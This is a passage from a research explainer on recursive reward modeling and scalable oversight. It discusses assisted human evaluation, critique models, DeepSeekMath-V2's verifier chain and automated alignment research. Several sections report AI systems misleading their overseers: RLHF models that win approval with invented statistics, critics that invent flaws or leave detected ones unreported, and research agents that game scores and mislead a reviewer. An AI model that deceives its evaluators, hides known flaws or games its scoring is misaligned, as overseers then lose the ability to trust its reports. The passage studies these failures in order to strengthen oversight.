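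*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*,

which exceeds *p* only if

(1 − *p*)*b* > *p*(1 − *a*).

The left side is the gain from correcting the system's errors, and the right side is the loss from rejecting its correct answers. In this experiment, *p* was 0.75. The model was wrong on one question per person, or 192 in total, and people got 72 of these right, so *b* was 0.375. Their overall accuracy implies that *a* was about 0.82. They gained about 9 percentage points by correcting errors and lost about 13 by rejecting correct answers.

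The margin shrinks as the AI system improves. If the system were right 95% of the time and people still caught 37.5% of its errors, catching those errors would add less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. People would be more accurate than the system only if they rejected fewer than 2% of its correct answers.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people overcame the model's error. In 20 of them, the model simply supported the correct answer this time. In 40, people drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer by asking in several ways. Oversight needs this kind of skill, but people showed it in only 21% of the cases where the model's original answer was wrong.

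Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. They moved less toward the model's answer and were more often right when the model was wrong. Their final accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the planned statistical test showed no overall benefit. Their stated confidence matched their accuracy less well.

An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) was more encouraging. People who could chat with an unreliable model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who sent the model more than one message were less likely to be right. Many may have done well simply by answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest. This strategy beats the model only while people know things the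 model doesn't, and it doesn't require them to judge whether the model's reasoning is sound.

### Evidence without a verdict

What an assistant shows people may matter as much as how capable it is. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, studied this by having people judge whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker judged the same sentences. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, chose quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times per sentence, and the most common verdict became its answer. Its confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict.

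The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people 71%. Letting people decide these sentences and the fact-checker decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then gave different groups of people different parts of the fact-checker's work. The table shows how often people judged the 280 difficult sentences correctly.

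| What people saw | When the fact-checker's verdict was right | When its verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two full reports with opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Reasoning and verdicts helped people most when they were correct and harmed them most when wrong, so they gave no reliable benefit overall. Search results with quotations raised accuracy to 73.3%, compared with 69.3% for people without help. In the calculation above, people who saw only this evidence gained 25 percentage points by correcting errors and lost about 12 by changing correct answers to wrong ones.

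When people with this kind of help decided the difficult sentences by majority vote, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people voted without help. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because the unassisted votes came from an earlier round. In a later round, people without help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%, and combining their votes with the fact-checker's verdicts gave 90.3% accuracy. By then, the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing people the fact-checker's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than they were alone.

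Legal work shows a similar pattern. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a randomized trial with debt-collection cases in which one side asks to win because the other hasn't responded. Reviewers were faster and more accurate when they used an assistant that highlighted passages and gave citations. The paper also cites an earlier experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students, in which highlighting the important parts of a legal complaint cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

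Of the four kinds of help that Leike and colleagues list, these results favor background information over finished answers to sub-problems. But pointing to evidence only works if the user can understand it. A person can read a quoted sentence and see that it contradicts a claim, but if an assistant highlights 12 lines of machine code, most people will have to rely on an explanation of what the lines do.

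Jain and colleagues give several reasons to keep a person involved in evaluation even if an AI system judges better than an assisted person. An agent that learns to exploit the weaknesses of AI judges may still fail to fool a person. AI judges may come to sabotage the evaluation. And people's preferences change, so an AI system can't be expected to work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them. These reasons can apply even if the person is no more accurate on average, but only if the person notices at least some of the cases in which the assistant is wrong.

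### Flaws that don't exist

An assistant can report a flaw that isn't there. McAleese and colleagues found that critics that reported more nonexistent bugs also tended to catch more real ones, since a longer list of complaints is more likely to include any particular bug. The researchers could adjust the balance by generating 28 critiques and choosing one by its predicted rating plus a bonus for each passage it commented on. A larger bonus produced longer critiques, with more real bugs and more nonexistent ones. The researchers didn't know which balance would be best for training.

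If the user believes an invented flaw, sound work gets a poor rating, and the agent learns to avoid something that wasn't wrong. This risk increases as the agent improves. Suppose a critic reports a serious flaw in 80% of flawed outputs and in 20% of sound ones. If 50 out of 100 outputs are flawed, it makes 40 true reports and 10 false ones. If only 5 are flawed, it makes 4 true reports and 19 false ones, so more than four in five of its reports are false even though the critic is as skilled as before.

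CriticGPT may be especially prone to this because most of its training examples contained a planted bug, so a critic that always reported a bug would usually be right.

A user can often check whether a reported bug is real by running the program. Saunders and colleagues warn that in other subjects it may be impossible to tell a misleading critique of good work from an accurate critique of bad work. Another system could check whether the reported flaws are real, but this adds a level to the recursion.

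### Reports that persuade without informing

A report can also become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Recchia and colleagues cite an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which an AI system argued for one answer to a question. That answer was right half the time, so a judge who always agreed would have been right only half the time. With more capable systems, judges agreed more often and were less accurate.

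In that experiment, the system had instructions to defend wrong answers. Jiaxin Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* whether ordinary training from human feedback has a similar effect when nobody intends it. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

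Training barely improved the models' correctness, but people approved of their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. After training, people accepted 65% of wrong answers in one question-answering experiment, up from 41%, and 70% in another, up from 47%. They accepted 48% of wrong programs, up from 30%. The trained models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their programs were harder to read and more often passed the few simple tests that people tried.

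In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this evidence. They examined the code behind the experiments and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to exploitation. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claims, but they didn't redo the others.

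The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how often normal training produces misleading models, and better evidence of what happens when the reward is badly flawed. In the programming experiment, for example, a program earned the full reward by passing the two easiest tests. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues chose this rule to imitate people, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. When models trained on true correctness were wrong, they misled people far less often.

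These models produced answers and programs rather than critiques, and the people who judged them had no assistance. But an assistant trained on ratings of its reports has the same incentive. If the user rates reports with precise statistics more highly and can't check the statistics, training will favor precise statistics, whether or not they are true. The assistant could then make the user more confident about an agent's work without making them better at judging it.

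### When people stop checking

Even an honest assistant can make a person less careful. Jain and colleagues warned people in several places that the fact-checker's summaries and evidence might mislead them and that its verdict could be wrong, but people still too often followed wrong verdicts that came with reasoning. Some researchers recommend that people commit to a judgment before they see the AI system's advice. Everyone in the four-question experiment by Recchia and colleagues did this, and they were still less accurate than the model. The chance of a £6 bonus for questioning the model well made no detectable difference.

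Doing more research doesn't necessarily help either. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people long answers from GPT-4 and let them investigate the claims online. Half also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its answers. Afterward, both groups had more confidence in the answers, including the wrong ones. Someone who expects an answer to be right may look mainly for pages that agree with it.

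Relying on the assistant can be reasonable for any single judgment. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, a person has to check 20 reports, on average, to find one error. But a reward model learns from all the judgments. If the assistant always errs in the same kind of case and the person always follows it, an agent trained with that reward model can learn to exploit those cases.

Developers can measure this tendency even if they can't eliminate it. Leike suggests deliberately making an output better or worse and testing whether people given various kinds of help notice the difference. A developer could also alter the assistant's reports, for example by deleting a critique's mention of the most important flaw, and count how often people still find that flaw.

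### Flaws the assistant detects but doesn't report

An assistant may also have information about a flaw that never appears in its critique. Saunders and colleagues devised a way to measure this by comparing two methods of choosing the better of two answers:

- **Detection.** The model estimates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the experimenters choose the answer with the lower estimate.
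- **Critique.** The model writes a critique of each answer. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the experimenters choose the answer with the less serious flaw.

If the answers chosen by detection are better than those chosen by critique, the model's estimates must reflect something useful that its critiques didn't convey to the person. This difference in quality is the detection-critique gap, which Saunders and colleagues call the discriminator-critique gap.

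The models were better at detecting flaws than at pointing them out in critiques for summaries and for 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle with a list of conditions to satisfy. For addition and reading comprehension, critique did better than detection. The gap for summaries stayed about the same size as the models became more capable, so more capable models didn't report the flaws they could detect any more completely.

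A gap doesn't show that a model is hiding anything. For example, a model might recognize a careless writer's style and predict a flaw without having found one. Its prediction would be useful, but the model would have no specific error to report.

Leike considered the gap surprisingly small. His team had since struggled to produce a clear example of it in simple tasks or in code, and he asked why a large problem would be so hard to demonstrate. But he found it worrying that the gap didn't shrink in larger models. He also thought a model would struggle to hide flaws it had detected, because supervised training should find any simple pattern in the model's internal activations that predicts flaws.

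Both that training and the measurement of the gap need examples in which somebody has correctly marked the flaws. For summaries, people decided which answers were better. If a model detected a flaw that all of those people would overlook, choosing an answer without it wouldn't have counted as an improvement, and the measured gap would have been too small. The result is therefore most reassuring about flaws that people can already recognize.

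Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the general problem as eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when people know too little to check. Leike discusses their example of an AI system that predicts biological processes in great detail but can't explain them well to people. It could use these predictions to design a drug. An assistant of similar ability would have the same difficulty explaining whether the drug was safe. People would have to run a trial, which might end before slow-acting side effects appeared.

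Leike accepts that recursive reward modeling wouldn't work well here unless developers had enough of a safety margin to train on real outcomes. His rule is to reject unsupported work, such as the code that relies on a number no one has proven to be prime. Following it could lead people to reject an effective treatment that the system had correctly predicted to be safe. They would then have to use an older drug or develop a new one themselves. Leike thinks it is unclear how much people would lose this way in practice.

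His rule protects the user from an agent that can't support its claims, as long as the assistant reports that the support is missing. It offers less protection if the assistant fails to report a flaw. Suppose the drug comes with a plausible explanation and good results from a short trial. The assistant's internal activations indicate that liver damage is likely after ten years, but the assistant leaves this out of its report. The user sees evidence for the drug and none against it, so has no reason to reject it.

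Leike argues that an assistant doesn't have to report every flaw if people can find the rest another way, possibly by reading the information directly from the model's internal activations. He cites early work that might make this possible. When Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tried a method of this kind on their trained programming model, it detected wrong programs hardly better than chance. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

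### An assistant trained by the person it helps

The user relies on the assistant because their own judgment isn't good enough, but they used that same judgment to train the assistant. If the user mistakes invented flaws for real ones, training will favor critiques with invented flaws. The user will then accept the same mistakes when judging the agent. Agreement between the user and the assistant may therefore not be independent evidence that they are right.

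Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their critic learned from the same group of people it later helped. It was still useful, because people can recognize many flaws they don't find themselves. Someone who has skimmed a story may miss that it takes place in a video game, but will see it immediately when the critic quotes the line about Minecraft. The critic learned from judgments like this one and could check every summary for similar flaws without tiring.

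The circularity is harmless in such cases because the user can judge the assistant's work unaided. Occasional mistakes are also harmless if different people make different ones. If five people each have an independent 80% chance of judging a critique correctly, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. If all five make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80% of the time, and an assistant trained on such votes will learn those mistakes.

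The fact-checking experiment gives some idea of which case is more realistic. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of about five or six people was right 80.6% of the time. If five people had voted independently, with the same chance of error on every sentence, the majority would have been right about 90% of the time. Many of the errors must therefore have been on sentences that most people found difficult, and more votes of the same kind wouldn't correct those errors.

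When the standard is the user's own preference, such as which of two prose styles they like better, there is no separate fact that both the user and the assistant could get wrong.

People can easily overestimate how much of an assistant's work a user can judge, because the user may be able to catch a false report without help but not an omission. When an assistant reports a bug on line 40, the user can look at line 40. But to rate the critique properly, the user also has to know whether it missed a worse bug on line 300, which means evaluating the whole program.

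McAleese and colleagues ran into this difficulty at the first level. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse, which they suspected was because people agreed less often about which critique was better when they had no known bug to compare it with. Planting bugs solved the problem because the contractors who rated the critiques had inserted the bugs themselves, so they knew what was wrong without having to find it. Developers benefit here because hiding a flaw can be much easier than finding one, just as encrypting a picture is easier than recognizing it once encrypted.

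Planted flaws can only partly replace judgment. The inserted bugs differed from the errors ChatGPT made naturally, and people can only plant flaws they can imagine. An expert could plant a known overheating problem in a chip design, but not a kind of failure that nobody has discovered yet.

If the user can't judge the assistant's work alone, its training needs another source of correction. The user might run a test, wait for the outcome if it comes soon enough, or get help from another assistant whose work they can judge. Without a check that the user can understand, training would reward the assistant for predictions that merely seem plausible to the user.

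## Has anyone trained a system through more than one level?

Several groups have used one trained model to help train another, and at least one has done this with a chain of three models. Their systems differ from the 2018 design in who judges, whom the trained evaluator helps, and how much human judgment remains.

### Summarizing whole novels

OpenAI tried the idea on books in 2021, with a team that Leike and Christiano managed. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarize entire novels. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, but the model could only take in 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so it had to work in layers:

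1. A fixed program cuts the book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens each.
2. The model summarizes each passage. It also sees its summaries of earlier passages, so that it can follow the story.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarizes the result.
4. The model keeps summarizing its own summaries until a single one covers the whole book. This usually takes four layers, counting the passages as the first.

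One model wrote the summaries at every layer. Human labelers wrote example summaries for it to imitate, then chose the better of two summaries it had written. The model then trained on these choices by reward modeling.

The layers saved labelers a lot of time. Labelers needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it, which is over 50 times as long as a single task in the tree took.

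Wu and colleagues say their method is a form of recursive reward modeling if the lower-level summaries are meant to help a person judge the higher-level ones. A labeler comparing two summaries of the middle third of a novel does get this help, because they read short summaries of that part instead of the part itself.

But the model works from the same short summaries, so the method divides the task as well as its evaluation, whereas the 2018 design divides only the evaluation. The lower summaries were also never rewarded for being useful to a judge. Each task was a separate training episode, and no reward passed between layers.

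The labelers judged each summary only against the text that the model had received. In *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, a man asks the heroine for her hand for a dance, but the model saw only a short passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A labeler at the next level would have read about a marriage proposal and had no reason to mark down a summary that repeated the mistake.

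Wu and colleagues considered a setup closer to the 2018 design. Labelers would judge a summary against the part of the book it covered, using the lower summaries as an aid and checking the original when something looked contradictory. The researchers chose the simpler version because their models couldn't take in enough text, and because the alternative would have complicated their software and made the labelers' work harder.

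### How good the summaries were

The researchers ran the final test on 40 of the most popular books of 2020, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book in full, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Unlike the labelers during training, they knew the book's contents. They gave a 6 to more than 5% of the best model's summaries and a 5 to more than 15%, scores that human summaries sometimes received too. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones.

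Many of the summaries read like a list of events. The model confused characters, lost track when a story jumped between scenes, and sometimes missed the point of a book, as in a summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* that never mentioned his presidency.

Some of these faults probably come from dividing the book. Resentment between two characters, for example, may build up through details that are each too minor for a chapter summary. Summaries of whole books were also rated lower than the output of any separate task in the tree, which the researchers attribute to errors accumulating from layer to layer.

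The labelers' working times give some direct evidence on whether evaluation is easier than generation. At the bottom layer, reading a passage and writing a summary took about 6.5 minutes. Choosing between two finished summaries took 1.8 minutes, about 28% as long, when labelers made three such choices per passage. The ratios were similar at all heights of the tree. The choices were also useful for training. A small model trained on 10,000 written examples and 10,000 choices clearly outperformed one trained on 20,000 written examples.

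This is good evidence that judging a summary stays easier than writing one at higher layers. But the researchers designed the layers to be alike, since every task in the tree was to summarize a short text. And a labeler can choose the better of two summaries without noticing a mistake that both contain.

The evidence is less clear on how many levels of *training* worked. A model trained only on the opening passages of books, plus the first task of the second layer, did about as well on whole books as a model trained on the entire tree. The largest model got noticeably worse with more training on the entire tree. Poor lower summaries may have made the higher ones hard to judge, since labelers agreed with each other less when the text was less coherent, but the researchers couldn't rule out a software bug or chance. The experiment shows a benefit from training on two layers, and above that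 the model mostly applied what it had already learned.

### A verifier and its own judge

DeepSeekMath-V2, which the AI company DeepSeek released in November 2025, comes closer to a chain of separate evaluators. It writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language rather than in code that a computer can check. Developers often train models in mathematics by rewarding correct final answers, but many proofs have no final answer to grade, and a model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second model, the verifier, to judge the proofs.

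They began with 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier model write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of these. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a broadly sound proof with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof got 0. The verifier then learned to write an analysis of a proof, listing any problems, and to end with a score of its own. If *s* is the experts' score and *s′* is the verifier's, its reward was

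*R*(score) = 1 − |*s′* − *s*|,

as long as the analysis followed the required format.

The verifier can earn this reward with a wrong analysis. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that might be zero, and the experts give it a score of 0. The verifier could miss the division, report a sign error that doesn't exist, and still earn the full reward by also giving the proof a 0.

To close the loophole, experts also scored the verifier's *analyses*, again with 0, 0.5 or 1. They asked whether the reported problems were real and whether they justified the verifier's score. A third model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these expert scores. Shao and colleagues then trained the verifier again with the reward

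*R*(verifier) = *R*(format) × *R*(score) × *R*(meta),

where *R*(meta) is the meta-verifier's score for the analysis. Because the terms are multiplied, a correct verdict no longer makes up for invented reasons. The imaginary sign error now earns nothing if the meta-verifier recognizes it as imaginary.

The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for testing. The verifier had just been trained to score well with the meta-verifier, so some increase was to be expected even if it had only learned which analyses the meta-verifier rates highly. The accuracy of the verifier's own scores stayed the same, so on these figures the extra level improved only the analyses.

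### Training the prover

The verifier's score then became the reward for the model that writes the proofs. When Shao and colleagues asked this model to assess its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made self-assessment part of the reward. The model writes a proof and an analysis of that proof, and earns

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (score of the self-analysis).

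The self-analysis scores well if it gives the proof the same score as the verifier and its reasons pass meta-verification. A model that submits a worthless proof and calls it perfect earns 0. If it submits the same proof and correctly explains what is wrong, it earns 0.24, and a correct proof with an accurate self-analysis earns 1. This scoring rewards the model for finding and fixing its mistakes before it answers.

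As the proofs improved, their remaining errors became harder to find, and labeling them took experts longer. Shao and colleagues first gave the experts several of the verifier's analyses to review alongside each proof. This was assisted evaluation much as the 2018 paper describes it. They then automated the review:

1. The verifier analyzes each new proof many times.
2. When an analysis reports a problem, the system runs several meta-verifications of it. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm the problem.
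3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis finds a problem that survives meta-verification, the proof gets a 1. The system discards any remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones completely. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but give no figure. The label of 1 deserves the most caution, because it means only that the verifier found no flaws. If the verifier misses a flaw every time, the flawed proof would be labeled correct in its next round of training.

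The best evidence that the chain worked is how experts graded the finished proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. To get these results, the model started with 64 proofs for each problem and analyzed each proof 64 times, for 4,096 analyses. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 checks.

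### Building the advantage, and replacing the judge

Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek say that their field lacked a gap between generating and verifying written proofs, and that this was holding back further progress. Models trained on final answers often declared proofs valid despite obvious errors. People could find errors in proofs without a reference solution, so evaluation was easier than generation for human experts, but the models had to be trained to have this advantage.

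Each improvement in the proofs reduced the verifier's advantage, and the researchers had to restore it by using more computing time for verification. They think that reviewing a reported problem is easier than finding one, and that models learn to do it from fewer examples. If so, the premise also held one level up, and the automatic labels depended on it.

The chain has the same structure as the 2018 design. The meta-verifier corresponds to A1, whose work experts can judge without help. It helps train the verifier, A2, which helps train the prover, A3. But in the 2018 design each agent informs a user, who then gives the rating, whereas DeepSeek's evaluators gave the ratings themselves, except during the period when experts labeled proofs with the verifier's help.

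The experts could also judge competition proofs without help, given time. That made it possible to check the system properly, but the results don't show whether the chain would work on tasks that no expert can judge, which are the tasks the recursion was meant for.

### Right choices for wrong reasons

The loophole that Shao and colleagues closed is common among generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers before choosing the better one. Developers usually reward such a model when its choice matches a human label. A model is unlikely to guess the right number in a mathematics problem, but a guess between two answers is right half the time.

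*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reward model compared two answers on the causes of the French Revolution. The model rated both as factually correct and chose the first for its better structure. The human reviewer also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical errors. In the paper's tests, models typically gave flawed critiques for 20–30% of their correct choices, and one small model did so for 44%.

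They counted a critique as flawed if another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found too little overlap with what a human reviewer had written. This probably overstates somewhat how many critiques were flawed, since a critique can make a good point that the reviewer didn't mention.

Wang and colleagues tested this way of measuring critiques on 49 examples that they had labeled by hand:

| Judge | Accuracy without a human critique | Accuracy when comparing main points with a human critique |
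|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

Without a human critique for comparison, two of the three models judged critiques no better than chance, though the sample is small and none had been trained specifically for this. These models couldn't judge critiques reliably without either training or a reference, even if judging a critique may be easier than writing one.

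Wang and colleagues then added a bonus to the reward when a correct choice came with a critique similar to a human's. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, made better choices after this training than after training on the choices alone. Because human critiques are expensive, the researchers trained another model, MetaRM, to predict the reward, including the bonus, on examples without human critiques. They kept updating MetaRM as the reward model's critiques changed, for the same reason that a user has to keep rating an agent during training.

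Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, replaced MetaRM's single number with a more detailed evaluator, which they call MetaCritic. For each pair of answers, one part of MetaCritic lists the points that a good critique should make. Another part marks each point as covered correctly, missing or misstated. If *m* points are correct, *u* are missing and *e* are misstated, the critique scores

2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*).

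A critique that covers three points correctly, omits one and misstates one scores 6/9, or about 0.67. As in the earlier method, it gets this score only if the final choice is right.

Simpler checks of critiques, such as DeepSeek's meta-verifier, test whether the reported problems are real but don't directly detect problems that the verifier missed. MetaCritic's list of expected points can reveal some of these omissions if the list is good.

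Another AI model made the first lists from human critiques, which only 12,000 of the 60,000 training examples included. On the other 48,000, MetaCritic earned a reward when critiques that had led to the right choice scored higher on its list. The only human judgment in those examples was the label marking which answer was better.

Li and colleagues report gains over comparable methods on seven benchmarks, using two base models. These benchmarks mainly measure how often a reward model picks the preferred answer, so the gains are stronger evidence that the method works as a whole than that its critiques became sounder.

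The following table compares the systems with the 2018 design.

| System | Who judges the final output in training | Who gets help with judging | Trained levels | Where human judgment enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 design | The user | The user | As many as the task needs | Ratings at every level |
| OpenAI's book summarizer | Labelers, through a reward model | Labelers, who read summaries of the text | Two with a clear benefit, out of about four | Examples and choices at every layer |
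| DeepSeekMath-V2 | The verifier | Experts, for part of the labeling | Three: meta-verifier, verifier, prover | Scores for proofs and analyses, until the last two rounds |
| Reward model with MetaRM | The reward model | Nobody | Two: MetaRM and the reward model | Choices throughout, written critiques for some examples |
| Reward model with MetaCritic | The reward model | Nobody | Two: MetaCritic and the reward model | Choices throughout, written critiques for a fifth of the examples |

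### Supervising alignment research

None of these systems did alignment research, the work Leike most wanted to supervise. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he gave up the idea of a once-and-for-all solution to alignment and proposed building a "minimal viable product", an AI system that makes faster progress on alignment than people can. Recursive reward modeling would only have to scale far enough to supervise that system.

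Leike thought this goal eased several requirements. The system could have narrow knowledge, no internet access and no long-term goals of its own. It wouldn't need to compete with other products, so slow and expensive supervision might be acceptable. But its output would need closer scrutiny than most. People would use its research to build the next generation of AI systems, so a system that wanted power over people could try to gain it through that research.

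One objection is that a system able to automate alignment research could also speed up AI development in general, because most daily work in alignment is ordinary machine-learning research. That would leave less time to make the resulting systems safe. Leike replied that developers would automate machine-learning research anyway, and that they could then move computing power to alignment whenever it fell behind. The plan therefore works only if they choose to move it.

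He also said that developers should avoid relying on a model to generalize correctly to work that nobody evaluates, since they would be "flying blind" and might find out too late that it had failed. People should be able to check each assistance task separately, then use the resulting assistants to check the harder tasks above. DeepSeek's last two rounds of training fell short of this standard, apart from the quality checks. OpenAI's labelers judged summaries at every layer, but they checked them against the book's text only at the bottom layer. Higher up, they checked summaries against other summaries.

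Laboratories have since studied the parts of this plan separately. OpenAI tested assisted evaluation with CriticGPT, and Google DeepMind tested it with a fact-checker. Anthropic has worked on automating alignment research. Its April 2026 post, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, discusses whether language models could help to align themselves and what people will do once models are smarter than them. In a related study co-authored by Leike, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and they outperformed human researchers. The weaker model has much the same role as a user whose own judgment isn't good enough.

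### What counted as success

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which Anthropic researchers published in August 2026, shows how developers can automate some alignment research without assisted human judgment. The researchers had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in other models, such as deception, flattery and inventing facts. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result.

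The scores came from public benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

It combined these fractions using their geometric mean, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a method that halved the problem on two benchmarks but changed nothing on a third scored zero. The researchers also rejected methods that damaged general abilities, and tested the best ones on a hidden benchmark and with Petri, an automated tool that tries to provoke bad behavior from a model in simulated conversations.

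Chen and colleagues say they chose problems for which evaluations fixed in advance, "rather than open-ended human judgment", could decide whether a method worked. They cite an argument that automated research is dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because errors can slip past flawed human judgment. AI models still did some of the judging. They graded free-form answers on some benchmarks, and a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each method's code before the agent could run it.

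For each of the ten failures, the agents' best method scored higher than the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Human researchers, 28 in total, had submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

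In a further experiment, an agent based on the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. This resembles Leike's picture of each generation helping to align the next. But the agent had been working to raise Petri scores, so the audit wasn't an independent test.

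A monitor also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about what its method did. Claude Opus 4.8 both ran the agents and confirmed the cases, so the count may leave out kinds of cheating that it doesn't recognize.

People who build a fixed benchmark do much of the evaluation in advance, as programmers do when they write good tests for code. But they first have to know about a failure and find a way to measure it. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, which would leave the agents with nothing to improve. They give scalable oversight, the problem recursive reward modeling was meant to solve, as an example of research that is hard to supervise.

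## Do errors grow from level to level?

Each agent in the chain learns from judgments that an earlier agent helped the user make, so a mistake near the bottom can affect every level above it. Leike and colleagues say that whether errors accumulate is an important open question. Mistakes by one agent, A(k−1), might lead to larger mistakes in the next, A(k), or the training process might correct itself so that small mistakes fade. They add that if errors stay bounded and reward modeling produces aligned agents, one can argue by induction that the whole hierarchy is aligned.

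### The induction argument

Induction proves a statement about every natural number by proving it for the first number and then showing that it passes from each number to the next. For recursive reward modeling, the argument would run as follows:

1. Base case: A1 is aligned, because the user can judge its work unaided.
2. Step: if A(k−1) is aligned, then a user with its help can train an aligned A(k).
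3. Conclusion: every agent is aligned, however long the chain is.

If the step always works, nobody ever has to judge A10's work unaided. But no real agent is perfectly aligned, and Leike and colleagues don't require one to be. They write that complete trust in a system is both impossible and unnecessary. The base case therefore establishes only that A1 is *nearly* aligned, and the step has to start from there.

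Errors can add up across levels even if each step satisfies "if A(k−1) is nearly aligned, then A(k) is nearly aligned," unless "nearly" allows the same amount of error both times. Similarly, if a locksmith cuts each new key from the previous copy, and each copy can differ from the last by up to 0.05 millimeters, the twentieth copy may be a full millimeter off and no longer open the door, even though every key is nearly identical to the one before it.

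Repairing the argument would require choosing a limit *E* and showing that if A(k−1)'s error is at most *E*, then A(k)'s error is also at most *E*. A step that always adds a little error fails this test, whatever the limit. Leike and colleagues also suggest the practical target of being confident that new systems are more aligned than current ones. If each agent were more aligned than the one before it, errors would never grow, and A1's error could serve as the limit. This would be hard to achieve, because at each level the agent's task is harder and the user does a smaller share of the evaluation.

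### When one failure breaks the chain

The way errors combine matters a lot, as two simple examples with invented numbers show. In the first, each level either succeeds or fails completely, and one failure ruins the result. If each level fails independently 5% of the time, a chain of *n* levels works with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 81% for 4 levels and 32% for 22. Those are the depths needed to bridge a tenfold gap when evaluation is 0.5 or 0.9 times as hard as generation, respectively. For 22 levels to work 81% of the time, each level would have to fail less than 1% of the time.

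Branching makes this worse. A tree with four levels and two parts per evaluation contains 30 helper tasks, and if all of them must succeed, the overall chance of success falls to 21%.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, multiply probabilities in the same way but estimate them from games between language models. They study what they call nested scalable oversight, a series of steps that must all succeed. In each step, a trusted model oversees a stronger, untrusted one. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one.

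They measure skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has rating *G* and its opponent has rating *H*, the overseer wins with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11. Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings in every game, one as overseer and one as opponent. They then fitted a line relating each rating to the model's general capability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The full version of the fit also has a flat section at each end, because a model may be too weak to play at all or may already play as well as the game allows.

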